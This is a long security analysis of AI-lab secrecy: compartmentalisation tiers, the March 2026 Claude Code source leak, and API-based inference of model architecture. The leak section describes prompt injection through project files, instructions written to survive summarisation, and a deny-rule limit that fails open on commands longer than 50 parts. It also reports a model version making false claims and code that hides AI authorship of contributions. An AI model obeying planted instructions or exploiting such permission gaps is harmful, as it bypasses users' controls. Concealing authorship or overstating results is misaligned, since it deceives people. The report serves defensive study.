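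Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the 2025 version of this indictment as their example of the risk from former employees. But Ding uploaded the files while he still worked at Google, so revoking his access when he resigned would have been too late. Several ISL3 measures fit his method better. One stops staff from copying sensitive text into applications the company does not manage. Another labels each sensitive file and prevents the computer from sending it to outside cloud storage. Monitoring software can also track each employee's normal activity and raise an alert when someone uploads far more than usual. The badge trick calls for an ISL4 measure, in which a security team compares building-entry records with other data, such as travel records.

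These controls protect files, but much of what a researcher knows is not in a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that something they remember is a trade secret. Current employees can also give secrets away unintentionally. In a technique called elicitation, a spy steers a friendly conversation, perhaps at a conference dinner, towards the information they want. AI researchers are easy targets because their field values open discussion and the line between a protected method and a publishable one is often unclear.

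Limiting how much any one person knows is a more dependable protection than training, confidentiality agreements or prosecution. Training and agreements help, but a company cannot monitor every conversation or erase anyone's memory. Prosecution can deter other thieves, but Ding's conviction came more than three years after the first uploads and could not make the information secret again.

### How compartmentalisation works

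Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that no person, account or system can reach all of it. RAND's experts strongly agreed that it is the foundation for protecting research methods. A company might separate its model designs from its ways of processing training data, or its current products from its plans for future research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company choose the boundaries but describe how firmly it should enforce them at each level.

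| Level | How the company separates information | Examples of other measures | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it | Access by job role, encrypted disks, company control of phones and laptops, exit procedures for leavers | They have to ask to see another team's work |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords, lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements; software enforces the boundaries and logs transfers | Temporary administrator rights, limits on copying and screenshots, monitoring for unusual behaviour, background checks | They often get a summary instead of the original; no personal devices or USB drives; spot checks |
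| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; the operating system tracks copies of sensitive files; two people must approve access to the most sensitive material | Networks cut off from the internet, soundproofed and shielded rooms, hidden markers in each copy | No cloud-based AI coding assistants; approval for foreign travel; remote work only from approved sites; searches on leaving secure areas |
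| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments; data moves between them on physical media, with two people present | Government-standard secure facilities, security clearances, mathematically verified system software | No remote work; no access to a second top-level compartment; possibly living on site |

Each level guards against a failure that could defeat the one below. ISL2 relies on managers' judgement, and a busy manager may forward the wrong document, so at ISL3 software checks whether the recipient is on the compartment's list. An intruder with administrator rights could switch off that check, so ISL4 encrypts each compartment with its own keys. Someone who controls every server in one compartment still cannot read the files in another. ISL5 removes the digital connection between compartments, so an attacker must attack each one separately.

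The informal approach of ISL2 is hard to maintain in a company that is growing quickly, because new employees cannot follow an unwritten rule about who should see what until someone teaches it to them. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, said in an account summarised by TechSpot that the company grew from 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his first year. By the end of that year, he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff.

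French-Owen also wrote that everything at OpenAI ran on Slack, an office chat service, and that "There is no email". Researchers use tools like this because they make sharing easy, but that also makes secrets harder to keep. A method posted in a busy channel is visible to every member, and an intruder who takes over any member's account can search for it. Hacktron's researchers noted that the accounts they compromised could have led them to Slack and email as well as to code. A company can keep using a commercial chat service at ISL2 if it encrypts and manages the service properly. At ISL4 this becomes much harder, because a single service that spans every compartment is the sort of shared system that RAND says companies should reduce or eliminate.

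AI assistants create a newer version of the same problem. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a method to an employee who has no permission to open the original file. Attackers can also use an assistant's access. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, called CamoLeak, that let attackers extract source code and access keys from private repositories. The assistant should therefore have no more access than the person asking the question, because giving it access to everything undoes the company's compartments.

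### A worked example

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate each of their levels with an imaginary recipe that lets a company train models with much less computing power than its rivals need. A researcher on another team, which chooses training data, wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. RAND's version has no headcounts, so the numbers here are assumptions for illustration.

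Suppose the company has 1,500 employees, each with one work computer. A team of 25 developed the recipe, five managers oversee the work and 20 administrators run the systems that store the recipe. At ISL1, any employee can open the recipe in the code repository. Copies also exist in the chat service, the document store and the backups, and an internal AI assistant can read all of them.

| Level | People who can open the recipe | Systems that hold it or can open it | What the data researcher receives |
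|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | 1,500 | 1,505 (every work computer and five shared services) | The full recipe |
| ISL2 | 50 | 52 (50 computers, the repository and its backups) | A summary from the team's leader, by way of her manager |
| ISL3 | 30 | 32 | A summary with the techniques removed, through a logged channel |
| ISL4 | 30, but only with a second person's approval | 32, on an isolated network | The same summary, after two approvals and with a hidden marker |
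| ISL5 | 25 | 27, in a separate building | The same summary, on physical media after a security officer's review |

At ISL2, only the team, its managers and the administrators can still open the recipe. The company has deleted the copies in the chat service and document store and blocked the assistant. At ISL3, the administrators have access only for specific jobs instead of permanently. At ISL5, the five managers lose access because they also oversee other compartments.

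The effect on outside attacks is easy to estimate. Assume that each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that these events are independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account that can open the recipe is then:

- 1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78%, at ISL1
- 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, at ISL2
- 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%, at ISL3

Most of this reduction comes from the step to ISL2, which is also the cheapest. ISL4 brings another large reduction because an attacker needs two of the 30 accounts. The chance of that is about 0.04% a year, roughly one-seventieth of the chance at ISL3.

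These figures hold only if accounts are compromised independently, and the Hacktron intrusion shows how that assumption can fail. A single flaw in the sign-on system put every employee who logged in to the forum at risk at once. If all 30 accounts relied on a system like that, one flaw could compromise all of them, and requiring two approvals would add little protection. The company would need separate logins for the compartment, or a physical security key that a stolen token cannot replace.

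The calculation also leaves out insiders. At ISL4, 30 people can still learn the recipe and remember it, and the second approval only makes it harder for one of them to copy the file unnoticed. The company could reduce that risk by dividing the recipe, so that one group knows the model design and another knows the training schedule. But the people who combine the parts would still need to know both, and they would become the obvious targets for a spy.

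### Where the experts disagree

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the more disruptive measures above ISL2 are worth the lost productivity and collaboration. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. The dispute was over whether a particular company's secrets are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

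Some of that loss is hard to measure. In the worked example, the data researcher receives a summary written by someone else, who may leave out the detail that would have changed her mind. She cannot look through the original for ideas that nobody thought to mention. RAND considers this a particular difficulty at ISL5, because AI researchers often need to combine methods from several areas and the rules would confine them to one.

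The recent cases seem to support the cybersecurity specialists who doubted that physical measures were worth the cost. A soundproofed room would not have stopped the Claude Code leak, the Hacktron intrusion or Ding's uploads, all of which involved weaknesses that cost far less to fix.

Eavesdropping can go unnoticed for years. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. American intelligence did not find the device until 1952. States also spy for commercial advantage. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil worth billions of dollars. A state could decide that an AI training method is worth a similar effort.

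Most AI companies are still some way from meeting ISL4. In December 2026, security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 for protecting their weights, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Each ISL includes the measures of the matching level for weights, so neither company could yet meet ISL4 for its research methods.

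A company can act before it settles the whole argument. Release gates, restricted tokens and need-to-know sharing are useful at every level and barely slow research. Shielded buildings and staff vetting need an early start, as do the slow parts of WSL4. Limits on travel and remote work can wait until the company has a secret that justifies them.

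## What a leaked codebase tells an attacker

The Claude Code leak of March 2026 exposed 512,000 lines of source code in about 1,900 files, but no weights or customer records, so it shows fairly clearly how useful source code alone is to an attacker. A company facing a leak of that size can sort the contents by what an outsider could do with them, then check how much of each category was already available. A good deal of Claude Code was available before the leak because every customer had the finished program on their own computer.

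Customers already had a large compressed JavaScript file. To run, a compressed program still needs its messages, numbers and lists of blocked commands, so these stay in the file. In *Claude Code Source Leak*, an analysis for the security company Straiker, Zhou (2026) pointed out on the day of the leak that anyone could already extract this material with some effort. Zhou thought the readable source mainly removed that effort.

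| Contents | What the shipped program already gave away | What the readable source added |
|---|---|---|
| Permission logic | The checks in compressed form, and their behaviour under testing | Clear names, the order of the checks, comments on past flaws |
| Numeric limits | The numbers, mostly without labels | What each number controls, and why engineers chose it |
| Trusted inputs | The settings and project files that the program reads | Which text the program keeps longest in a long conversation |
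| System prompts | The full wording | When the program uses each prompt |
| Defences against copying | Probably the name of a flag | The flag's purpose |
| Unreleased features | Little, if the build software removed inactive code | Names, designs and working code |

### Permission logic

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a customer's computer, and its permission system is the main limit on what the model can do there. Users write rules that allow some commands automatically, block others, or make the program ask first.

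Outsiders could work out much of this system without the source. In *An Evening with Claude (Code)*, a report for the security company SpecterOps, Chester (2025) identified 19 tools in an earlier version of the compressed program and how each one handled permissions. According to InfoQ, the leaked version had roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission check. Anthropic probably added some of them in the five months between the two versions.

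The readable source also revealed the order of the checks and the reasoning behind them. Zhou counted more than 25 checks on commands. Some can approve a command immediately, which skips the later checks. The program also uses three different parsers to split commands into parts, and their results don't always match each other or those of the shell, the software that runs the commands. If a check interprets a command differently from the shell, it can allow a forbidden action.

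Comments next to the checks describe gaps that Anthropic has already closed. They help the engineers who maintain the code, but they also save an attacker from trying those gaps and suggest where to look for similar ones.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes three layers of permission checks in Claude Code and a refusal counter. After a set number of refusals in one session, the program goes back to asking the user. An attacker who knows about the counter can expect repeated attempts to change how the program responds, which would be tedious to discover by trial and error.

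### Trusted inputs and numeric limits

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of that text works as instructions. When someone opens a project, Claude Code loads a guidance file called CLAUDE.md, settings files, and connections to outside tools. An attacker who controls one of these can try prompt injection, planting text that the model will mistake for a legitimate instruction.

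Five weeks before the leak, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that malicious project settings could run commands and steal API keys when a user opened an untrusted repository.

Long conversations exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so Claude Code repeatedly trims and summarises them. The leaked source shows which text it discards early and which it keeps. Zhou predicted that attackers would use this knowledge to write instructions that survive the summary. The model could not then distinguish them from the user's own instructions.

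*Inside Claude Code* reports that the program writes a summary of 20,000 tokens as a conversation nears its limit. After compressing a whole conversation, it adds back up to 5,000 tokens from each recently opened file. Most such numbers are harmless, but they become dangerous when a security check depends on them.

### Prompts, decoys and plans

The system prompts were the least secret part of the code. In 2025, Chester watched Claude Code's network traffic and read the instructions it sent to Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model that screened commands for hidden additions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who wanted the prompts could already find them as plain text in the program. Another thought the leak still helped attackers, because someone who knows the exact wording can write malicious text to match it. Both can be right, since most attackers would not have bothered to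 look for the prompts until thousands of people were discussing them in public.

The leak posed a greater risk to Anthropic's defence against distillation. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* describes a flag that adds decoy tool definitions to the system prompt, so that a competitor who trains a model on Claude's outputs will train it on false information. Tenki, a company that sells code-review software, explains that the program only sends the flag and Anthropic's servers insert the decoys. A competitor who reads the code therefore learns that decoys exist but does not get a list of them. That knowledge is still useful, because decoys work less well on someone who is looking for them.

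The leaked code revealed unreleased features that almost no one outside Anthropic knew about. Zscaler, a security company, counted 44 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. More than 20 of them controlled features that Anthropic had not shipped. One feature, KAIROS, would let Claude Code keep working in the background while the user is away. TechSpot reported that the name appears more than 150 times in the code. Attackers could study KAIROS before customers had it, but competitors probably gained more, because they could see what Anthropic was building and how far along it was.

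Other details in the code could damage Anthropic's reputation or its business relationships without helping anyone attack a computer:

- *Inside Claude Code* reports notes on a model with the codename Capybara. Its eighth version made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.
- Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, found the names of more than 120 companies written into the code. Some get better treatment than others. For example, the program displays output from certain companies' tools more neatly.
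- Scientific American described code that appears to scan users' messages for signs of frustration, such as insults, and to log them.
- The same article described code that removes references to Anthropic when the tool contributes to public software projects, so that a person appears to have written all of it. Kim, in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, analysed this feature and others on the day the code came out.

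A company that asks only whether a leak helps hackers will miss this group, even though it may need to contact the affected partners and customers within hours.

### The limit that switched off blocking rules

On 2 April 2026, two days after the leak, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* described a flaw in how Claude Code enforced deny rules, which users write to forbid particular commands. The security company traced the flaw to a limit Anthropic had added to keep the program responsive.

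A single line can contain many commands. Claude Code used to analyse each one, but very long lines made the interface freeze, so Anthropic set a limit of 50. If a line had more, the program skipped both the analysis and the deny rules, and asked the user whether to go ahead. In Adversa's test, Claude Code blocked a forbidden command on its own, but only asked for permission when the same command was in a line with 51 commands.

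The engineers thought this was safe because, according to a comment in the code, people hardly ever write lines that long. But a model might write one if a malicious project file contained instructions to do so. Large projects often need dozens of steps to build, so a long list of instructions would not look suspicious.

Security engineers say a check like this "fails open" because, when it cannot finish, it permits the action or, as here, asks whether to allow something that is banned. A check that "fails closed" blocks anything it can't assess. The same error can occur wherever a program limits how long a check may run or how much it may examine, and an attacker can exploit it by deliberately exceeding the limit.

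Adversa suggested either blocking every line above the limit or checking the deny rules before applying it. Checking first is better for users because it preserves long legitimate commands, and Adversa itself says that matching commands against deny rules takes little compute. That weakens Adversa's main claim, that Anthropic skipped the rules because security checks use too many tokens. Adversa also says that Anthropic introduced the limit after the interface froze, and that only the deeper analysis was slow.

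The leaked source made the flaw quick to find. The comment stated both the limit and the assumption behind it. The repository also held a newer parser, not yet active, that checked deny rules before it stopped analyzing a long command. Anyone who compared it with the public version could see that the public version lacked that step. Adversa says it found the flaw within hours of the code becoming public, with help from an AI agent.

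An outsider could have found the same flaw in the compressed program. When a command exceeded the limit, a prompt told users that it had too many parts to check individually, and searching for that message would probably have led to the right code. But the outsider would first have needed a reason to look there.

Adversa called the flaw critical, but it removed only one of several barriers. An attacker still had to get someone to open a malicious project, and in ordinary use that person still had to approve the command. Adversa's argument is stronger for automated systems, where nobody is watching and the software may approve such requests by itself. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* reports that the model refused to run some of the obviously malicious commands in Adversa's tests. More convincing instructions might have got past it.

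The date of the fix is uncertain. In a note added on 4 April, Adversa said Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, released on 1 April. But the release notes, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* reproduces, list the relevant change under checks for PowerShell, a command language used mainly on Windows. Adversa's flaw was in the checks for Bash, the usual equivalent on Mac and Linux. Anthropic's *Changelog* records several related repairs to the Bash checks over the next two weeks, including one on 9 April that stopped certain deny rules from turning into mere prompts. Anthropic may have fixed the flaw in 2.1.90 without describing it precisely, or in one of these later versions.

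Deny rules had also failed before the leak. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) records that Claude Code could open a forbidden file through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes much the same problem four months later. Outsiders reported both flaws without the leaked source. An attacker who read these notices already knew that deny rules were a promising place to look for flaws.

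### Other findings, predictions and attacks

Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* illustrates how much work it takes to get from reading code to finding a usable flaw. The company started on the evening of the leak, and its AI-assisted search produced more than 100 possible flaws. Researchers reduced these to eight worth testing and confirmed three by running the program. At most 3% of the initial leads were confirmed, so a long list of suspected flaws soon after a leak is a poor measure of the danger.

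All three flaws came from passing text to the shell without checking it for hidden commands. They were in the parts of the program that locate other software, open a text editor and fetch login credentials. None of these parts goes through the permission system that controls the model's actions, so improving that system would not have fixed the flaws.

Phoenix reported its findings to Anthropic on the day of the leak. On 3 April, Anthropic closed two of the reports without treating them as vulnerabilities. It argued that an attacker who could change the setting behind one flaw could already run code on the machine, and that the login feature was working as designed. Phoenix replied that attackers can influence such settings through project files and automated build systems.

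NVD's *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the login finding as disputed. But VulnCheck, the company that assigned the entry, scored the finding 9.3 out of 10. On 10 April, Anthropic fixed a command-injection flaw in the code that locates other software. The flaw's description closely resembles the other report that Anthropic had closed a week earlier, which suggests that Phoenix was at least partly right.

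Other researchers expected attackers to build on the leak. Zscaler thought they would write more precise malicious projects and distribute tampered copies of Claude Code. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that they might build lookalikes that steal passwords. Zhou expected them to combine planted instructions with gaps between the parsers. Each step would look harmless because the model would be following the planted instructions as if they came from its user.

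As of early December 2026, no publicly known attack on real users appears to have clearly relied on the leaked code. Trend Micro and Zscaler found malware disguised as a copy of the code, but it exploited curiosity about the leak and required no knowledge of the code's contents. The lack of known attacks is somewhat reassuring, but investigators would find it hard to identify one, because a malicious project file looks the same whether its author studied the source or guessed.

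### What the leak did not include

Zscaler says the leak did not include model weights, safety pipelines or user data, and Bischoping says it did not include training data either. She compares the code to a blueprint of how the current version is designed to work. Anthropic says no credentials leaked, which is plausible because thousands of people have copied or studied the code and somebody would probably have noticed a working access key.

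Nobody can run Claude with this code alone. A copied harness still has to send its requests to a model, either Claude through a paid Anthropic account or a different model. An attacker who connects it to Claude has only black-box access.

The leaked code also reveals little about how the model will behave. An attacker can read every permission check, but a command reaches those checks only if the model outputs it. Which commands it outputs depends on its training, which the code does not contain, so the attacker still has to find out by experiment.

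### How quickly leaked code goes out of date

Chester's work in October 2025 was an early test of how long a leaked copy stays useful. Chester hoped to start from an account of a source map from an early release of Claude Code, but the program had changed too much. A published analysis of an earlier vulnerability was also out of date, so Chester studied the current compressed file instead.

The March 2026 copy also went out of date quickly. Anthropic listed 17 releases between 1 and 18 April, and several of them changed the permission checks. On 17 April it replaced the JavaScript file that customers received with a compiled program, which is usually harder to read. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company, reports that Claude Code had reached version 2.1.214 by 18 July. That is 126 version numbers after the leaked one, an average of more than one a day.

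An attacker who relies on the exact wording of a check may therefore have only days or weeks to use it. Knowledge of where the design tends to be weak lasts longer, and an attacker could still apply it to a later version, because a design with many separate checks and several parsers is hard to replace quickly. The July release still included fixes to make Bash checks fail closed, more than three months after Adversa had described this type of error.

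Frequent updates also have a drawback for customers who don't install them. Release notes describe what Anthropic has fixed, and the leaked source shows what the code looked like before. An attacker can use both to target people who still run an old version. Most customers receive updates automatically, so the risk is mainly to companies that pin their versions.

### Could attackers have reverse-engineered it anyway?

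Some developers argued that the leak mattered little because customers already had the program. Chester's work is good evidence for this view. The compressed file was hard to read, and the program shut itself down when it detected a debugger, a tool for examining software as it runs. Chester got around that check, found the function that approved commands and tested it directly, without waiting for the model to respond each time. The function's rules for one text-editing command were too weak, so the command could write to files without the user's permission.

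All this took one evening. Chester first contacted Anthropic on 24 October 2025, and the company released a fix a week later. Adversa and Phoenix had the readable source and still needed hours to find flaws, so the leak apparently saved a skilled researcher very little time.

The comparison is limited because Chester is a senior specialist who spent the evening on one small part of the program, while Phoenix searched far more of it at once. Adversa and Phoenix also used AI, and neither reports trying the same search on the compressed file, so we cannot tell how much of their speed came from the readable source and how much from the AI tools.

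AI has since made the source code less necessary. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported in October that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists rebuilt the source code of finished games, was closing because AI had made the work too easy. The site's administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several people years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra made projects that had required close collaboration trivial, although the administrator noted that good results still depend on human guidance and review. In November, *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) also reported that AI had made it much easier to take games apart and adapt them to other machines.

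Games are a favourable case for AI because success is easy to test by checking whether the rebuilt code produces the same program as the original. An attacker studying a coding agent only has to understand the functions that control what the agent may do, not reproduce the program exactly. They can check their understanding by trying commands, so the switch to a compiled program in April is unlikely to keep those functions secret for long.

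Competitors may not need leaked code to copy a product. Koebler described working imitations of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that appeared within a few days of each other, as well as games copied by people who had never looked at the original code. A competitor can use Claude Code, observe what it does and ask a model to build something similar.

But no tool can recover information that the shipped program doesn't contain. Compression had removed the comment that explained the 50-part limit. If the build software also removed inactive code, as it often does, the shipped version would have lacked the safer parser and most of the unreleased features. An AI model can generate plausible names and explanations for what remains, but it can't determine which flaws Anthropic's engineers had worried about or what they planned to release next.

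The developers who dismissed the leak were mostly right about the code customers already had, and AI has since strengthened their case, but they were wrong about the comments, unused code and plans. Adversa cites Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public. A deny rule that fails on a long command violates that principle whether or not the source leaks.

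### A triage list for any leaked repository

1. Search for passwords, access keys and personal data, including in old versions of files. Cancel any key that still works.
2. Compare the leak with the program that customers already have. The comments, unused code and internal notes that appear only in the leak are the main loss of secrecy.
3. Work out which safeguards run on customers' machines, where attackers can study them, and which run on the company's servers.
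4. Find every limit, timeout and error near a permission check, and test what happens when the program reaches it. Fix any check that fails open before anything else.
5. Read the comments for weaknesses that staff knew about, and look for places where they fixed one copy of a function but not another.
6. List the files, settings and outside tools whose text can influence the program. Check whether an attacker could use any of them to give it instructions.
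7. Tell the people responsible for unreleased products, business partners and public statements what the code contains about them.
8. Record the version that leaked and how many customers still use it. Estimate how soon updates will make each exposed detail useless, and deal first with the details that will last.

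## What outsiders can work out about a model's architecture and how it helps them

A company can prevent every leak described so far and still reveal part of its model's design through the API, because the scores, wording and speed of each answer depend on the model behind it. Most providers keep the design secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, for example, left out the architecture and model size. Outsiders have mostly tried to recover three numbers: the hidden size (how many numbers a layer uses to represent each token), the depth (how many layers there are) and the parameter count (how many weights the model has).

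### Finding the hidden size from logits

A language model ends each step with a single multiplication. Its layers turn the text so far into a hidden vector *h*, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden size. The model multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a vector *z* of logits, the raw scores for every possible next token:

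*z* = *Wh*

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size, so the model computes a long list of logits from a much shorter list of numbers. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden size of two. Each set of logits is a point in three-dimensional space, but *W* can only produce points on one plane. Someone who collects enough points will see that they lie on a plane and conclude that the hidden size is two, without seeing *W* or *h*.

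Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact on commercial models. They sent *n* different prompts and set the resulting logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. If *H* is the matrix of the matching hidden vectors, then:

*Q* = *WH*

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Every column of *Q* is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*, so the rank of *Q* cannot exceed *d*. It equals *d* if the columns of *W* are independent and the hidden vectors vary in all *d* directions. In practice, large models almost always meet both conditions once *n* is greater than *d*.

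Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, and an attacker obtains the logits for 5,000 prompts. The logit matrix *Q* then has 100,000 rows and 5,000 columns, but its rank is only 4,096 because the other 904 columns are linear combinations of the rest. If the attacker had stopped at 4,000 prompts, the rank would have been 4,000, which shows only that the hidden size is at least 4,000.

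Computers round their results, so the 904 surplus columns are never exact combinations of the others. Researchers use singular value decomposition, a calculation that measures how strongly the data vary in each independent direction. Here it would return 5,000 values, and a sharp drop after the 4,096th would show that the hidden size is 4,096. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and came within one of the true size for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

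### What the attack cost and how providers responded

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. But OpenAI's API returned logprobs (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. An attacker could use the bias to push any four tokens into the top five alongside a reference token, and so learn four logits per call. A full vector of 100,000 logits took 25,000 calls.

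*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reports the same weakness. Its cost estimates for an API like GPT-3.5's work out to about $5 per million calls. At that price, collecting full logits for the 5,000 prompts in the example would take 125 million calls and cost $625. An attacker who wants only the hidden size needs logits for slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt. Collecting them for 5,000 tokens per prompt would take 6.25 million calls and cost about $31.

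Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to try the attack on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that every size they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
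| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 had a width of 4,096. The singular values of its outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but developers usually choose powers of two, and faulty outputs can only make the width look larger. The researchers also guessed that the model used about seven billion weights for each token, since most known models of that width do. This guess is much weaker, because it rests only on what other developers have done.

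The last column of the table refers to *W*, the only part of the model that this method recovers. The attacker gets *W* multiplied by an unknown square matrix, which mixes its columns together. In the worked example, *W* contains 410 million numbers, about 6% of a seven-billion-weight model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because those layers are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last layer by itself.

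OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. If an API keeps the logit bias option but hides logprobs, an attacker can still find each logit by trial and error. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that a full vector then takes 800,000 calls instead of 25,000. The price of a complete set of vectors rises from $512 to $16,384.

Providers took time to restrict their APIs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's API still offered both logit bias and the logprob of the most likely token, which was enough to work out any other token's logprob, though slowly. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most providers had removed logit bias and returned a logprob only for the token the model chose.

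Recovering the last layer more exactly, without the unknown mixing, is much harder. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that the necessary queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. By their rough extrapolation, the calculation for the largest model would also take thousands of years.

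But outsiders may be able to use logits to learn about more than the last layer. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that logits collected across many prompts and many possible responses also have a low approximate rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts. A provider therefore has reason to limit access to logits even if it does not mind outsiders knowing the hidden size.

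### What a restricted API still reveals

Ellis and colleagues designed their attack, NightVision, for an API that returns only the logprob of each chosen token and doesn't let users set a logit bias. It samples repeatedly from prompts that produce highly varied outputs, until enough tokens have appeared under many of the prompts. The logprobs of those shared tokens form a smaller version of *Q*, and a sudden change in its spectrum again indicates the hidden size.

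Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, NightVision's estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. On the larger models, the average errors were about 40% for hidden size, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. For a true hidden size of 4,096, a 40% error would mean an estimate of about 2,500 or 5,700.

This imprecise answer took about 400 billion tokens for a typical target, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. That is 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method needs when the bias is available. Ellis and colleagues did not test any closed models, and a commercial provider would probably notice a customer buying 400 billion tokens of near-random text.

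An outsider can roughly estimate a model's size by asking it factual questions. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it must store them in its weights, and larger models can store more. Among 93 open models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

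Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores:

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

The ranges are wide because a small difference in score changes the estimate a lot. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 score about two points apart, but that changes the estimate by a third. Only two open models above a trillion parameters were available to calibrate the top of the scale. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably much too low, since Li found that recent Opus models refuse to answer more often and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

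Even so, Li's method estimates parameter count about as accurately as NightVision. When Li tested it on open models, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. It needs only ordinary text answers, so removing logprobs doesn't stop it.

### Timing

Outsiders can also learn from how long an API takes to reply. Many providers use prompt caching, which means they keep the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same words, so the later reply arrives sooner.

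In a decoder-only transformer, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the results for a shared beginning can be reused when the ending changes. In an encoder, every token's representation depends on the whole text, so a new ending changes all of them and none can be reused. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* to identify which type an OpenAI model was.

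OpenAI had not said what type of architecture it used for text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Gu and colleagues sent the model 5,000-token prompts that shared the first 95% and then differed. The replies were faster than replies to entirely new prompts. Without caching, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. The output also changed with the ending, so the API was not simply repeating a stored answer. These results mean that if the model is a transformer, it must be decoder-only.

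The same audit found that seven of 17 providers shared a cache between customers, so one customer could in principle detect what another had sent. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues warned them. Separate caches fix that privacy problem but do not hide the architecture, because an attacker can learn the model type from prompts stored in their own cache.

NightVision uses timing to estimate depth. For long prompts and very short answers, Ellis and colleagues model the response time *T* as:

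*T* ≈ *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*

*L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* is the length of the prompt and *d* is the hidden size. The attacker estimates *α* and *β* from open models, then measures the rate at which the target slows down as prompts get longer. Since *d* is already known, the attacker can calculate *L* from that rate. This part needs about 10 million tokens, or $10 at the price assumed above.

The method's weak point is *β*, which also depends on the provider's chips and software. The Qwen 3.5 family of open models needed a different value from the rest, and Ellis and colleagues did not test the method across varied commercial systems. An attacker who guesses *β* wrongly will get the wrong depth, however many measurements they take.

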